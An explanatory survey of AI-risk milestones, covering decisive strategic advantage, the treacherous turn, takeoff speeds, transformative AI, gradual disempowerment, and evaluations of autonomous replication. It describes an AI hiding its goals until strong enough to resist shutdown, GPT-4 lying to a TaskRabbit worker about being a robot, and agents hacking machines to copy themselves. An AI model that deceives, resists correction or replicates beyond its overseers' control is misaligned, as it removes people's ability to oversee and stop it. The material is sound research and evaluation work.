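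Another participant objected that an AI would not have to outproduce everyone, because it could steal what others made or concentrate on overpowering a few armies. Christiano thought conflict was more likely to hurt the AI's owners, because AI looked better suited to production than to war, and because governments could seize the assets of a company that grew too rich. He did allow for a sudden advantage in one case, if AI research abruptly became the most valuable thing in the world. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then have 90% of them.

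Participants in the same discussion argued over Cortés and Pizarro as examples of a small group beating a much larger one, since each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Sceptics replied that smallpox and many local allies had also helped them. Years later, Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, claims that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000, with technology that was better than Iraq's but hardly unfathomable. The war shows that a moderate technological gap can settle a battle. But the coalition had already built its guided weapons and aircraft, and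 it was fighting one country that had no nuclear weapons, so its victory doesn't show that a similar lead would be enough to dominate every country at once.

A country that could dominate the world might choose not to, as the United States did when it had a nuclear monopoly. Bostrom listed several reasons why people hold back. They dislike staking everything on a gamble, conspirators fear betrayal, and a nuclear war of conquest would have been appallingly destructive. He doubted that these reasons would restrain an AI. A single agent has no fellow conspirators, and if it always values more resources, a risky bid for control of the world might look worthwhile to it.

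### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is his reason for doubting that an AI's behavior now shows how it would behave if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines a period in which driverless cars crash less as they get smarter, and military drones kill fewer bystanders. People reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a seed AI in a closed environment, where it becomes more cooperative as it gets smarter, but when they let it out, it destroys them.

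The tests could not have warned them, because a weak AI does best by cooperating whether its goals are good or bad. If it misbehaved, people would shut it down or change it. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes how a strong AI can take by force what it used to get through trade, and can resist attempts to switch it off. Its goals may be the same as before, and only its strength relative to people has changed. The argument therefore fits well with decisive strategic advantage, a milestone that is also defined by relative strength.

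An AI might begin plotting only as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy, which for years it does by being helpful and earning money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it already has a decisive advantage, nobody can stop it. Otherwise, it may hide the idea until it does. An AI might even accept being shut down, malfunctioning in a reassuring way so that engineers put more trust in a successor with similar goals.

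This argument shows that good behaviour from a weak AI is poor evidence about a strong one, not that any AI has bad goals. People can therefore use it to dismiss almost any encouraging result. But researchers might find other kinds of evidence, for example by learning to read an AI's goals from its internal workings or by catching an early system that is bad at hiding its intentions. An AI might also overestimate its strength, or expect its developers to replace it soon, and act before it could win. That would warn people, but it might also do great harm.

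Even for someone who wants the advantage for themselves, winning a race to superintelligence is worth little if they cannot control the result. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view.

### The case for a slow takeoff

The strategic picture in *Superintelligence* depends heavily on one project getting far ahead of a world that has nothing comparable. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that this was unlikely. It is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something, so someone will build a slightly worse version of a superintelligent AI first. That version would already transform the economy and give its users nearly the same military abilities as the better one would. When the better one arrived, it would have to compete with many systems almost as good.

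He proposed a test that economists could apply. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy ever has, so even a "slow" takeoff would be obvious.

Believers in a fast takeoff often pointed to humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are fairly similar, though only humans build cities. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill with technology, so a few changes in that direction had an enormous effect. AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can, which should leave fewer large, easy gains to find. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which summarises his later debate with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky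 expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, in which case Christiano's test would never give a warning.

The word "slow" has caused much confusion. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, notes that Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, while Christiano's could be over in a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. Christiano's view implies that large changes come sooner, because weaker systems are already enough to cause them, but *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people will take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is a long way off.

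A continuous takeoff can also be very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years. In the model, systems well beyond human ability follow within another year.

### Could a slow takeoff still have one winner?

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that it could. He accepted Christiano's description of the future as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of four months to three years should be enough at the faster pace.

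Technology projects quite often have leads of that size. Kokotajlo also thought a project could keep its lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, since it could use everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own discoveries secret. He put the chance of a single project gaining a decisive advantage in a slow takeoff at 30% or more.

Christiano replied that no project is self-sufficient, because every project needs chips, energy and other companies' private technology, and has to trade to get them. Kokotajlo granted that a company that sold nothing would soon be poor compared with its rivals in an economy growing so fast. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, though he did not think a company could.

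Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake in his argument, one he thought his critics had missed. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If shared discoveries make everyone ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. Keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

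The table of doubling times makes the same assumption. Suppose capability doubles every 12 months and the leader is six months, or 1.4 times, ahead. If published research then speeds both projects up to one doubling a month, the leader stays 1.4 times ahead and its lead shrinks to about two weeks. The leader gets 64 times ahead only if each project speeds up when its own AI reaches a certain level of ability, which the follower's AI reaches six months later. So the size of the leader's advantage depends largely on whether the acceleration comes from inside each project or from discoveries they share.

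Kokotajlo accepted that his original argument had failed and that shared progress makes a decisive advantage less likely. He still thought fairly small leads would be enough to win. In his view, a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

### Catastrophe without domination

An AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to take over the world. It might gamble on a takeover that fails but kills many people. Some writers on AI risk therefore use a weaker term, "major strategic advantage", for a lead large enough to threaten catastrophe, which they roughly define as at least ten million deaths.

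Such an AI might not even be generally intelligent. One comment in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* gave hypothetical examples, including a trading system that arranges its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful financial firms, and a military system that protects itself with a very large bomb on a tripwire.

The best defence of Bostrom's higher threshold is that domination can make a bad outcome permanent. People who survive a lesser attack can fight back and perhaps rebuild, but nobody could resist an AI that already controls the world. A decisive strategic advantage is therefore a plausible point of no return if its holder has bad goals, but a poor marker of when the danger starts, because much of the harm could come earlier. People might also lose control gradually by handing decisions to many AI systems, without any one of them gaining such an advantage.

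## Transformative AI and danger defined by effects on society, from 2016

AI might change the world enormously without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage. In 2016, when Karnofsky was working out how much priority Open Philanthropy's grants should give to AI, he began by asking what the most significant developments in history were and whether AI could lead to another like them. His examples were the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and he thought there was a serious possibility that it could.

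His rough definition of transformative AI was AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as those two. That leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI meets if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop another technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
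- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The description about jobs concerns what AI could do, so a system might fit it before any employer had used it. But surveillance technology would count only once it had changed society. People who talked about transformative AI could therefore mean either what AI could do or its effect on society.

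Karnofsky preferred "transformative AI" to "superintelligence" because it covered AI with uneven abilities. A system that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it remained worse than people at many other things. Its risks might differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve attention. The broader term also suited his forecast, which relied on many possible routes to transformative AI, including some that would not require machines to copy most of what human brains do.

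### A target for grants and forecasts

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, though he was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. He relied heavily on long conversations with three friends who were fairly junior researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. A 10% chance was enough for a funder willing to bet on unlikely but very large effects to make AI a major priority, even without knowing when the danger would begin.

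Muehlhauser (2019) wrote in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. They had heard that AI would bring a "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something much smaller. To show the difference, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the original Industrial Revolution was far larger than any associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

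In a footnote, he explained that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect effects on that scale within the next few decades, but thought there was a decent chance that AI developments in that period would more or less "lock in" the later effects. He suggested that the eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of it had not happened yet. If AI follows the same pattern, the point of no return will come before most of the effects are visible.

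Other writers gave the term different meanings. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions. One covered AI that can do more than a narrow task but is not superintelligent, which would exclude the most powerful systems Karnofsky had in mind. They proposed distinguishing three levels of change. AI might permanently alter one important part of life, as nuclear weapons altered war. It might spread through the whole economy, as electricity did, or it might change civilisation as deeply as the Industrial Revolution. They thought all three involve change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the group's existing knowledge and resources. Trying to abolish electricity now, for example, would probably kill a catastrophic number of people.

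Irreversible change need not be bad, as with electricity, but their account suggests how a useful technology could become dangerous to give up long before anyone decided to depend on it.

The best-known attempt to date transformative AI was *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model by comparing training with biological processes, such as the working of a human brain and the whole of evolution, and then when somebody would be able to afford it. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, she gave the estimates based on these comparisons 90% of the weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky described the method as a way of putting bounds on the date rather than pinpointing it.

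In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander credits the Bio Anchors report with predicting the AI boom and recognising how much could be achieved by making models larger, but says that its central date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. The report forecast when transformative AI would arrive, and people could accept that forecast without believing that catastrophe would begin then. Still, because transformative AI was the largest change anyone expected, its forecast date was easy to treat as a deadline for preventing disaster.

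### From a social effect back to an ability

By 2021 Karnofsky thought that AI able to do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology would be enough to cause the transition. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he called this kind of AI PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement".

Karnofsky argued that a shortage of human minds holds back innovation. Computers already help researchers, but people still have to do part of the work, and the human population grows slowly. If AI could do all of it, developers could run more copies, the copies would find cheaper ways to make AI, and the savings would pay for more copies. A large and growing number of AI researchers only as good as human ones would be enough to sustain this loop. Karnofsky thought PASTA might also lead to the kind of self-improvement Yudkowsky had described,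 but his argument did not depend on it.

PASTA could be a collection of systems, with one writing papers, another checking them for errors, and a third assigning work to the rest. Karnofsky expected companies to develop such systems for separate purposes, each with its own way of making money, until some combination of them could do everything that used to need a human. In that case, it might be that nobody had set out to build PASTA, and a company testing its own model could miss an ability that existed only when customers combined several models.

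Unlike his 2016 post, this one discussed the danger. Developers would train PASTA largely by trial and error and might know little about how it worked. Karnofsky imagined a system that is rewarded whenever it gains control of more electric power, because such gains often accompany advances in technology. It might pursue electricity for its own sake, and people might not notice the difference until it was powerful. PASTA might also develop weapons that people then used against each other.

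The definition does not say how much faster science would have to go. The world could probably adapt to a doubling in the pace of research more easily than to a hundredfold increase. Even so, PASTA is easier to investigate than an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, because researchers can ask which parts of scientific work AI can already do. Limited to AI research, PASTA is very similar to the milestone that companies adopted later.

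### How useful systems could take control away

Seed AI and decisive strategic advantage both draw attention to a single project far ahead of everyone else. The best reason to look at effects on society instead is that people might lose control to many systems they chose to use, each of which works well enough that they keep it.

Christiano told two versions of this story in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first begins with the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. Suppose a city rewards an AI system for reducing reported crime. The system can improve its score by preventing crimes or by making them harder to report. When officials notice, they might ask residents how safe they feel, and the system might then learn to give residents a false sense of security. Christiano expected repairs like this to work for a while, until the systems became too complicated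 for people to repair. People would then hand that job to AI as well, which would also have measurable targets.

The same thing could happen to companies that pursue profit, and to laws that need only appear to solve problems. Investors might own valuable shares while their advisers manipulated them into thinking their money was having an effect. A government that tried to slow this down would soon fall behind other countries economically and militarily. Many people would feel something had gone wrong, but they would also be getting richer, and well-informed people would disagree about whether things were getting worse.

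In Christiano's second version, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training might select for them by accident, because a system that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well. At first, such systems would be useful and look harmless. A few might fail badly, for instance when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. If people fixed small failures quickly, they might never see one large enough to provoke a serious response. They would depend more and more on automation, until a war or a major cyberattack caused many systems to fail at once and people could not recover. People might also lose control without violence, if military leaders gave orders that had no effect.

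In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues dropped the assumption that any AI seeks power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting, but the institutions' dependence on human work influences them even when nobody is trying to. Labour has received about 60% of American national output for more than a century, and those wages let people buy what they want. A government that needs taxpayers has to let them prosper, and one that needs soldiers has to worry that they will refuse an order.

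If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, the dependence would disappear. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that did not. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and automated security forces would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. Norway is an exception, though it was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily.

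They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may stay rich, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose that an economy grows tenfold while people's share of its income falls from 60% to 12%. Their income still doubles. But if AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy until the things people need cost three times as much, people can afford a third less than before, even though total output looks excellent throughout.

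Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies and gave the money to everyone else, people would become dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Using the state to protect culture from AI-made propaganda has a similar drawback, because it gives officials more control over what people see. Their argument would still apply if engineers learned to make every AI system do exactly what its owner asked, since owners might compete in ways that harm people as a group. They admit that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan to stop the process.

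### Whether these accounts have a danger point

Some of these accounts still include a danger point, although they are often described as alternatives to the idea. In the first half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano says there may be no particular moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. But humanity still ends up unable to influence its future, so its last chance to do so must have passed at some time, even if people did not recognise it at the time. The second half includes a definite point of no return, after which people could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Christiano also thought that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the traditional story, with the same problems arising inside one AI laboratory.

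Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment does not need a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but they call the eventual loss of influence effectively irreversible, which implies that correction stops being possible at some point. That point could come at different times for the economy and the state. They suggest tracking how much of national output goes to AI and how many major corporate decisions AI makes, but neither measure has an obvious level at which to stop. A country where AI makes 40% of such decisions might be safe if people can easily take over again, while one at 20% might be in trouble if nobody remembers how to make them.

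Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who are much less worried about catastrophe, most clearly reject the idea of a critical point in AI development after which people cannot stay in control. Their paper *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things a human mind can do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that discussions of AGI's danger confuse capability, which belongs to a system, with power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. For example, an AI might be able to run a laboratory, but it has no power over one until somebody gives it access.

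### Late recognition and good transitions

People would probably recognise transformative AI late, which seriously weakens it as a warning. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3%. The revolution was remarkable because growth continued for decades, so somebody looking at only a few years of figures could easily have missed it. They also think it makes no sense to test in a laboratory whether an AI outperforms people at most jobs, because the answer depends partly on choices society has not yet made, such as whether to let AI run medical experiments on people.

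A transition also need not be a catastrophe. The measures of well-being that Muehlhauser charted improved dramatically after the Industrial Revolution, and AI could cause another improvement of that size. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people shared in the gains from earlier technologies because they were still needed. That is reasonable, but it places the danger in the loss of human influence rather than in the size of the transition. A terrible pandemic made with the help of AI could also come before the transition, while the economy looked much as it does today.

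The gradual accounts may also underestimate how people would react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* contains plenty of feedback that makes things worse and none that slows the process down. People act on what they expect, as when a rumour leads customers to empty their accounts and the bank fails. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise cause strikes, new political movements or open conflict well before the loss happened. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity" and thinks the most serious disruptions may come from these reactions as well as from the technology.

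Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't, and they think AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička is right that this is not inevitable, since governments have restrained profitable industries before. But resistance makes the outcome less predictable, not necessarily safer, because a backlash could start a conflict in which each side hurried to automate its army.

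### Would slow adoption leave time to correct?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI's effects should arrive gradually, as people find uses for it and reorganise their work around it. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank use programming as an example. Researchers develop a language model, a company turns it into a code editor, and individuals start making simple apps with it. Finally, society adapts, perhaps to everyone having highly personalised software. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. A hospital may need new training, new rules and a new contract with its insurers before it can use a system that already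 works in the laboratory.

Their evidence came mainly from decisions with serious consequences. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior or what would happen to them, such as whether a defendant would commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. They also cited an August 2024 study that found 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

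If AI is a normal technology, people have many chances to notice problems and change course. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that risks become real when somebody deploys AI, so safety efforts should concentrate on deployment. It recommends resilience, meaning institutions that can absorb surprises and respond quickly, on the grounds that nobody can predict AI's social effects well. It also predicts that companies will have good business reasons to keep AI under supervision, and says regulators should strengthen those reasons where necessary.

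The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies use their own systems to speed up research. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Few hospitals had bought complicated prediction tools, but in one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without any formal decision by their employers. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

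These figures show that people can adopt AI very quickly when it needs no new equipment. They are weaker evidence of how quickly people give up control. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides what to do, and could go back to working without it tomorrow. Knowing how many doctors follow the chatbot when they disagree with it would be more useful for judging danger.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so slow adoption elsewhere, such as in medicine or law, would not stop them from using it to build better AI. If this produced a superintelligence, that system could help remove the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to change the rules. The group agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that progress would have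 no sudden break, but it expects growth to be dangerously steep, like the slopes of Mount Everest.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so an AI cannot escape them by improving its own design. The disagreement therefore depends on whether those limits would hold against a system that can influence the people who maintain them. Past technologies such as electricity offer little evidence on this, because they could not persuade anyone to change the safety rules that governed them.

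Slow adoption is also a weaker answer to the concerns in *Gradual Disempowerment* than to fears of a sudden takeover. More time helps only if people use it to change course, and they may not if each step towards automation benefits whoever takes it. Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses will want to supervise AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think businesses that do will lose out to competitors. Both could be right about different industries. An airline whose AI causes a crash will lose customers, but a manufacturer that lets AI choose its suppliers may save money without giving anyone outside the company a reason to object.

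Kapoor and Narayanan rejected the idea of a critical point, but they thought recursive self-improvement might be possible and supported early warning systems for it. They planned to turn their project for testing AI agents into a system that would show when agents had abilities that could transform particular fields. Toner (2026), writing about the vagueness of "AGI", recommends that anyone who expects a sudden change say which milestone would cause it and why. One of her examples is the full automation of AI research.

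## Autonomous replication, 2022 to 2025

From about 2022, evaluators looked for signs that an AI could pay for computers, run copies of itself on them and keep going without human help. They called this autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Before releasing a new model, a developer can test whether it can set up a server, but not how it will affect the economy.

### Why evaluators chose replication

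Much of the early work came from ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center that later became METR. Beth Barnes, who led the team, explained its focus in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine *Asterisk*. She argued that most technologies can do only limited harm by themselves because a person has to decide when to use them, but that an AI that sought power and could operate without people would not have that limit.

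Replication would also make an AI harder to switch off. A company can shut down a model that runs only on its own servers. But if copies run on rented machines in several countries and each pays its own bills, somebody has to find and stop all of them.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, the ARC Evals pilot study, said that an AI is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

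- earn an income, whether honestly (by freelancing, say) or through cybercrime
- turn that income, or anything else it has, into more computing power
- install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try a different one

The definition does not require an AI to escape from its developer, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody leaked or stole the weights. In that case, the AI would not need to escape.

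People worried about what a large population of AI copies could do over several years. Thousands or millions of copies could earn money to run still more copies, and might train more capable successors. The copies might also get better at something especially dangerous, such as designing biological weapons. Even ordinary crimes like blackmail and ransomware could do serious harm at that scale.

Barnes gave the threshold as "whether the model could plausibly autonomously replicate itself, assuming no human resistance". The team did not take into account when people would notice the copies and shut them down, or whether the copies could compete with other AI systems for paid work. If an AI replicated in a test, the team would assume it could do so on a large scale.

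This made replication an early warning threshold, one that a model could cross while still being fairly easy to stop in practice. Barnes wanted developers to check any model significantly more capable than GPT-4 against the threshold before scaling it up, and to scale up in small steps rather than multiplying the training compute by 100 all at once.

### The first tests

ARC Evals tried this approach on GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. The team imagined the easiest route to an AI takeover, picked out the hardest steps and turned them into tasks. When GPT-4 failed, the evaluators asked whether it would have succeeded with slightly better tools, gave it those tools and tried again.

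GPT-4 had no good way to use the web, so a person followed its instructions about what to click. The team could not train the model further, so they sometimes corrected its false statements by hand, or had it suggest several actions and chose the best one. They wanted to know whether GPT-4 would still fail after they removed the problems a developer could easily fix.

In the best-known episode, GPT-4 used the odd-job site TaskRabbit to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and claimed to have a vision impairment. It was much worse at carrying out longer plans. It could list everything needed for a phishing campaign, which tricks people into giving away their passwords, but it would send an email linking to a fake website it had not built yet.

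The pilot study was more systematic. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents by connecting language models to software that let them run commands and use the web. Three agents used versions of GPT-4, and the fourth used Anthropic's Claude. Each attempted 12 tasks, making 48 runs in all. The easiest task was finding a password in a set of files. Others included creating a Bitcoin wallet, making a phone call, installing a small language model on a rented server and running a phishing attack against a student who had agreed to take part.

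The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one phishing run of more than a hundred actions, the agent researched the wrong person, made an unconvincing copy of a login page and got stuck trying to sign up for web hosting. Another agent had to make sure its own program would restart after a crash. While testing its solution, it issued a command that would have shut the agent itself down if the real program had been running on that machine.

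Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were "far from capable of ARA". This was reasonable, because they had chosen tasks that they thought any system capable of ARA could almost certainly do, so failing them is good evidence that an agent cannot replicate. An agent that passed them might still be unable to replicate.

The result also applied only to those agents. The released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an earlier version, although the training in between had aimed to make the model more helpful and less harmful, not better at replicating. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests gave little assurance about next-generation models with 100 times the effective compute.

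The evaluators were also testing the models' ability rather than their willingness, so when a model refused a step on ethical grounds, they edited its answer to make it continue.

### From a test to a policy trigger

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, was based on a framework from Barnes's group and grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's models at the time fell under ASL-2. A model that showed early signs of being able to replicate would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, including better protection against the theft of its weights.

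The policy defined those early signs as a 50% overall success rate on a set of tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. The tasks were meant to be simpler than full replication, so this trigger was also an early warning. The five tasks that Anthropic listed were placeholders.

OpenAI put replication in a category called model autonomy. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of the critical level, which a model could reach if it was able to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction. A model could also reach that level by copying its own weights past existing security, or by doing AI research without human help.

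Models remained far from that level in 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported no successes in 100 trials on replication tasks, though GPT-4o completed some smaller steps. The tasks included loading an open-source language model using a cloud computing account that the testers supplied, and doing simple software engineering for fraud. Some tasks were simplified and came with hints. The versions of o1, OpenAI's next major model, that the company tested also failed both of the main tasks related to replication.

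### Anthropic's checkpoint

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the replication trigger with what it called a checkpoint, which a model would reach if it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This was about as hard to reach as the old threshold, but the old threshold required ASL-3 safeguards, while the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or be close to meeting it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

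According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic had originally made replication a trigger "to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that replication abilities at the levels it had first considered would not require ASL-3. The same version added a threshold for automated AI research.

Critics called this a weakening. They argued that an AI able to replicate was already worrying, and that Anthropic had replaced this trigger with a much more dangerous capability without properly explaining why. They also disliked the loss of the 50% pass mark. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer would now judge whether a model was far enough below a threshold, and a company under commercial pressure could loosen its standards as its models improved.

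Defenders replied that the original commitment had always been weaker than it looked. Besides using placeholder tasks, the first policy let Anthropic decide after a test that the test had been too cautious. One critic withdrew part of their complaint after rereading the first policy. The new version also required Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be far stricter than the danger required.

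The critics were right that an automatic consequence had disappeared, and aiming to be "close to meeting" a security standard is a weaker commitment than being required to meet it. Anthropic's judgement about the level has held up better. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes. That is within the range Anthropic had used, though on different tasks. METR still thought models on the same trend were very unlikely to manage what it called rogue replication in the following six months.

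This supports moving the trigger to a higher ability level, but it does not explain why Anthropic had no higher trigger for replication. It also does not show whether Anthropic made the change because its models were getting close to the old trigger.

### OpenAI's research category

OpenAI made a similar change in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which split model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement became a "Tracked Category", which means OpenAI sets thresholds for it and must have safeguards ready when a model crosses them. Replication and long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without direction) became "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without setting such thresholds.

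A risk must meet five criteria to be a Tracked Category. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Evaluators must be able to measure the ability, the threat must be severe, and existing tools must not already make it possible. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said its understanding of how replication would cause harm was not yet mature enough for replication to qualify.

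The definition sets a high bar. Replication counts only if an AI survives, gains resources and causes severe harm through illegal acts without using an ability that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. If a population of copies attacked power stations, that would come under cybersecurity, and if it made a pathogen, that would come under biology. This avoids counting the same danger twice. But people worried about replication because it could make other dangers larger and harder to stop, and the definition covers rather little once those dangers are excluded.

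*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that replication should stay at the top level. It argues that defending only against threats one can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially when an AI is acting on its own. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary, welcomes the new research categories. Both reactions make sense, because a research category is better than ignoring the problem but doesn't limit which models OpenAI can release.

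### Models improve after the policies change

By the time OpenAI moved replication to a research category, models were no longer scoring zero. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had developed RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations covering the abilities an AI would need in order to replicate. These abilities fall into four groups: obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping that copy running. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

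AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

An AI with a 60% success rate on separate tasks could have a much lower chance of replicating, because it would have to complete several stages in a row. With four stages and an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all four in only 13% of attempts. It might do better if it could retry failed steps, or worse if a failure alerted somebody. The best models also did worse at the later stages, installing copies and keeping them running, than at obtaining money and computing power. AISI pointed out that the tasks were simplified and that an AI in the real world would also have to avoid detection. It thought models were unlikely to succeed under real-world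 conditions.

A 2026 experiment joined several of the steps together. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether an AI agent could break into another computer, install a working language model there and get it to answer requests. They work at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, and they ran more than 1,000 trials in all. The results for successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI were:

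| Model | Released | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

Claude went from 6% to 81% in nine months. The last column is lower for GPT-5.4 because it refused to take part in more than half of its runs. Refusals offer some protection, but someone with a model's weights can often train it to stop refusing.

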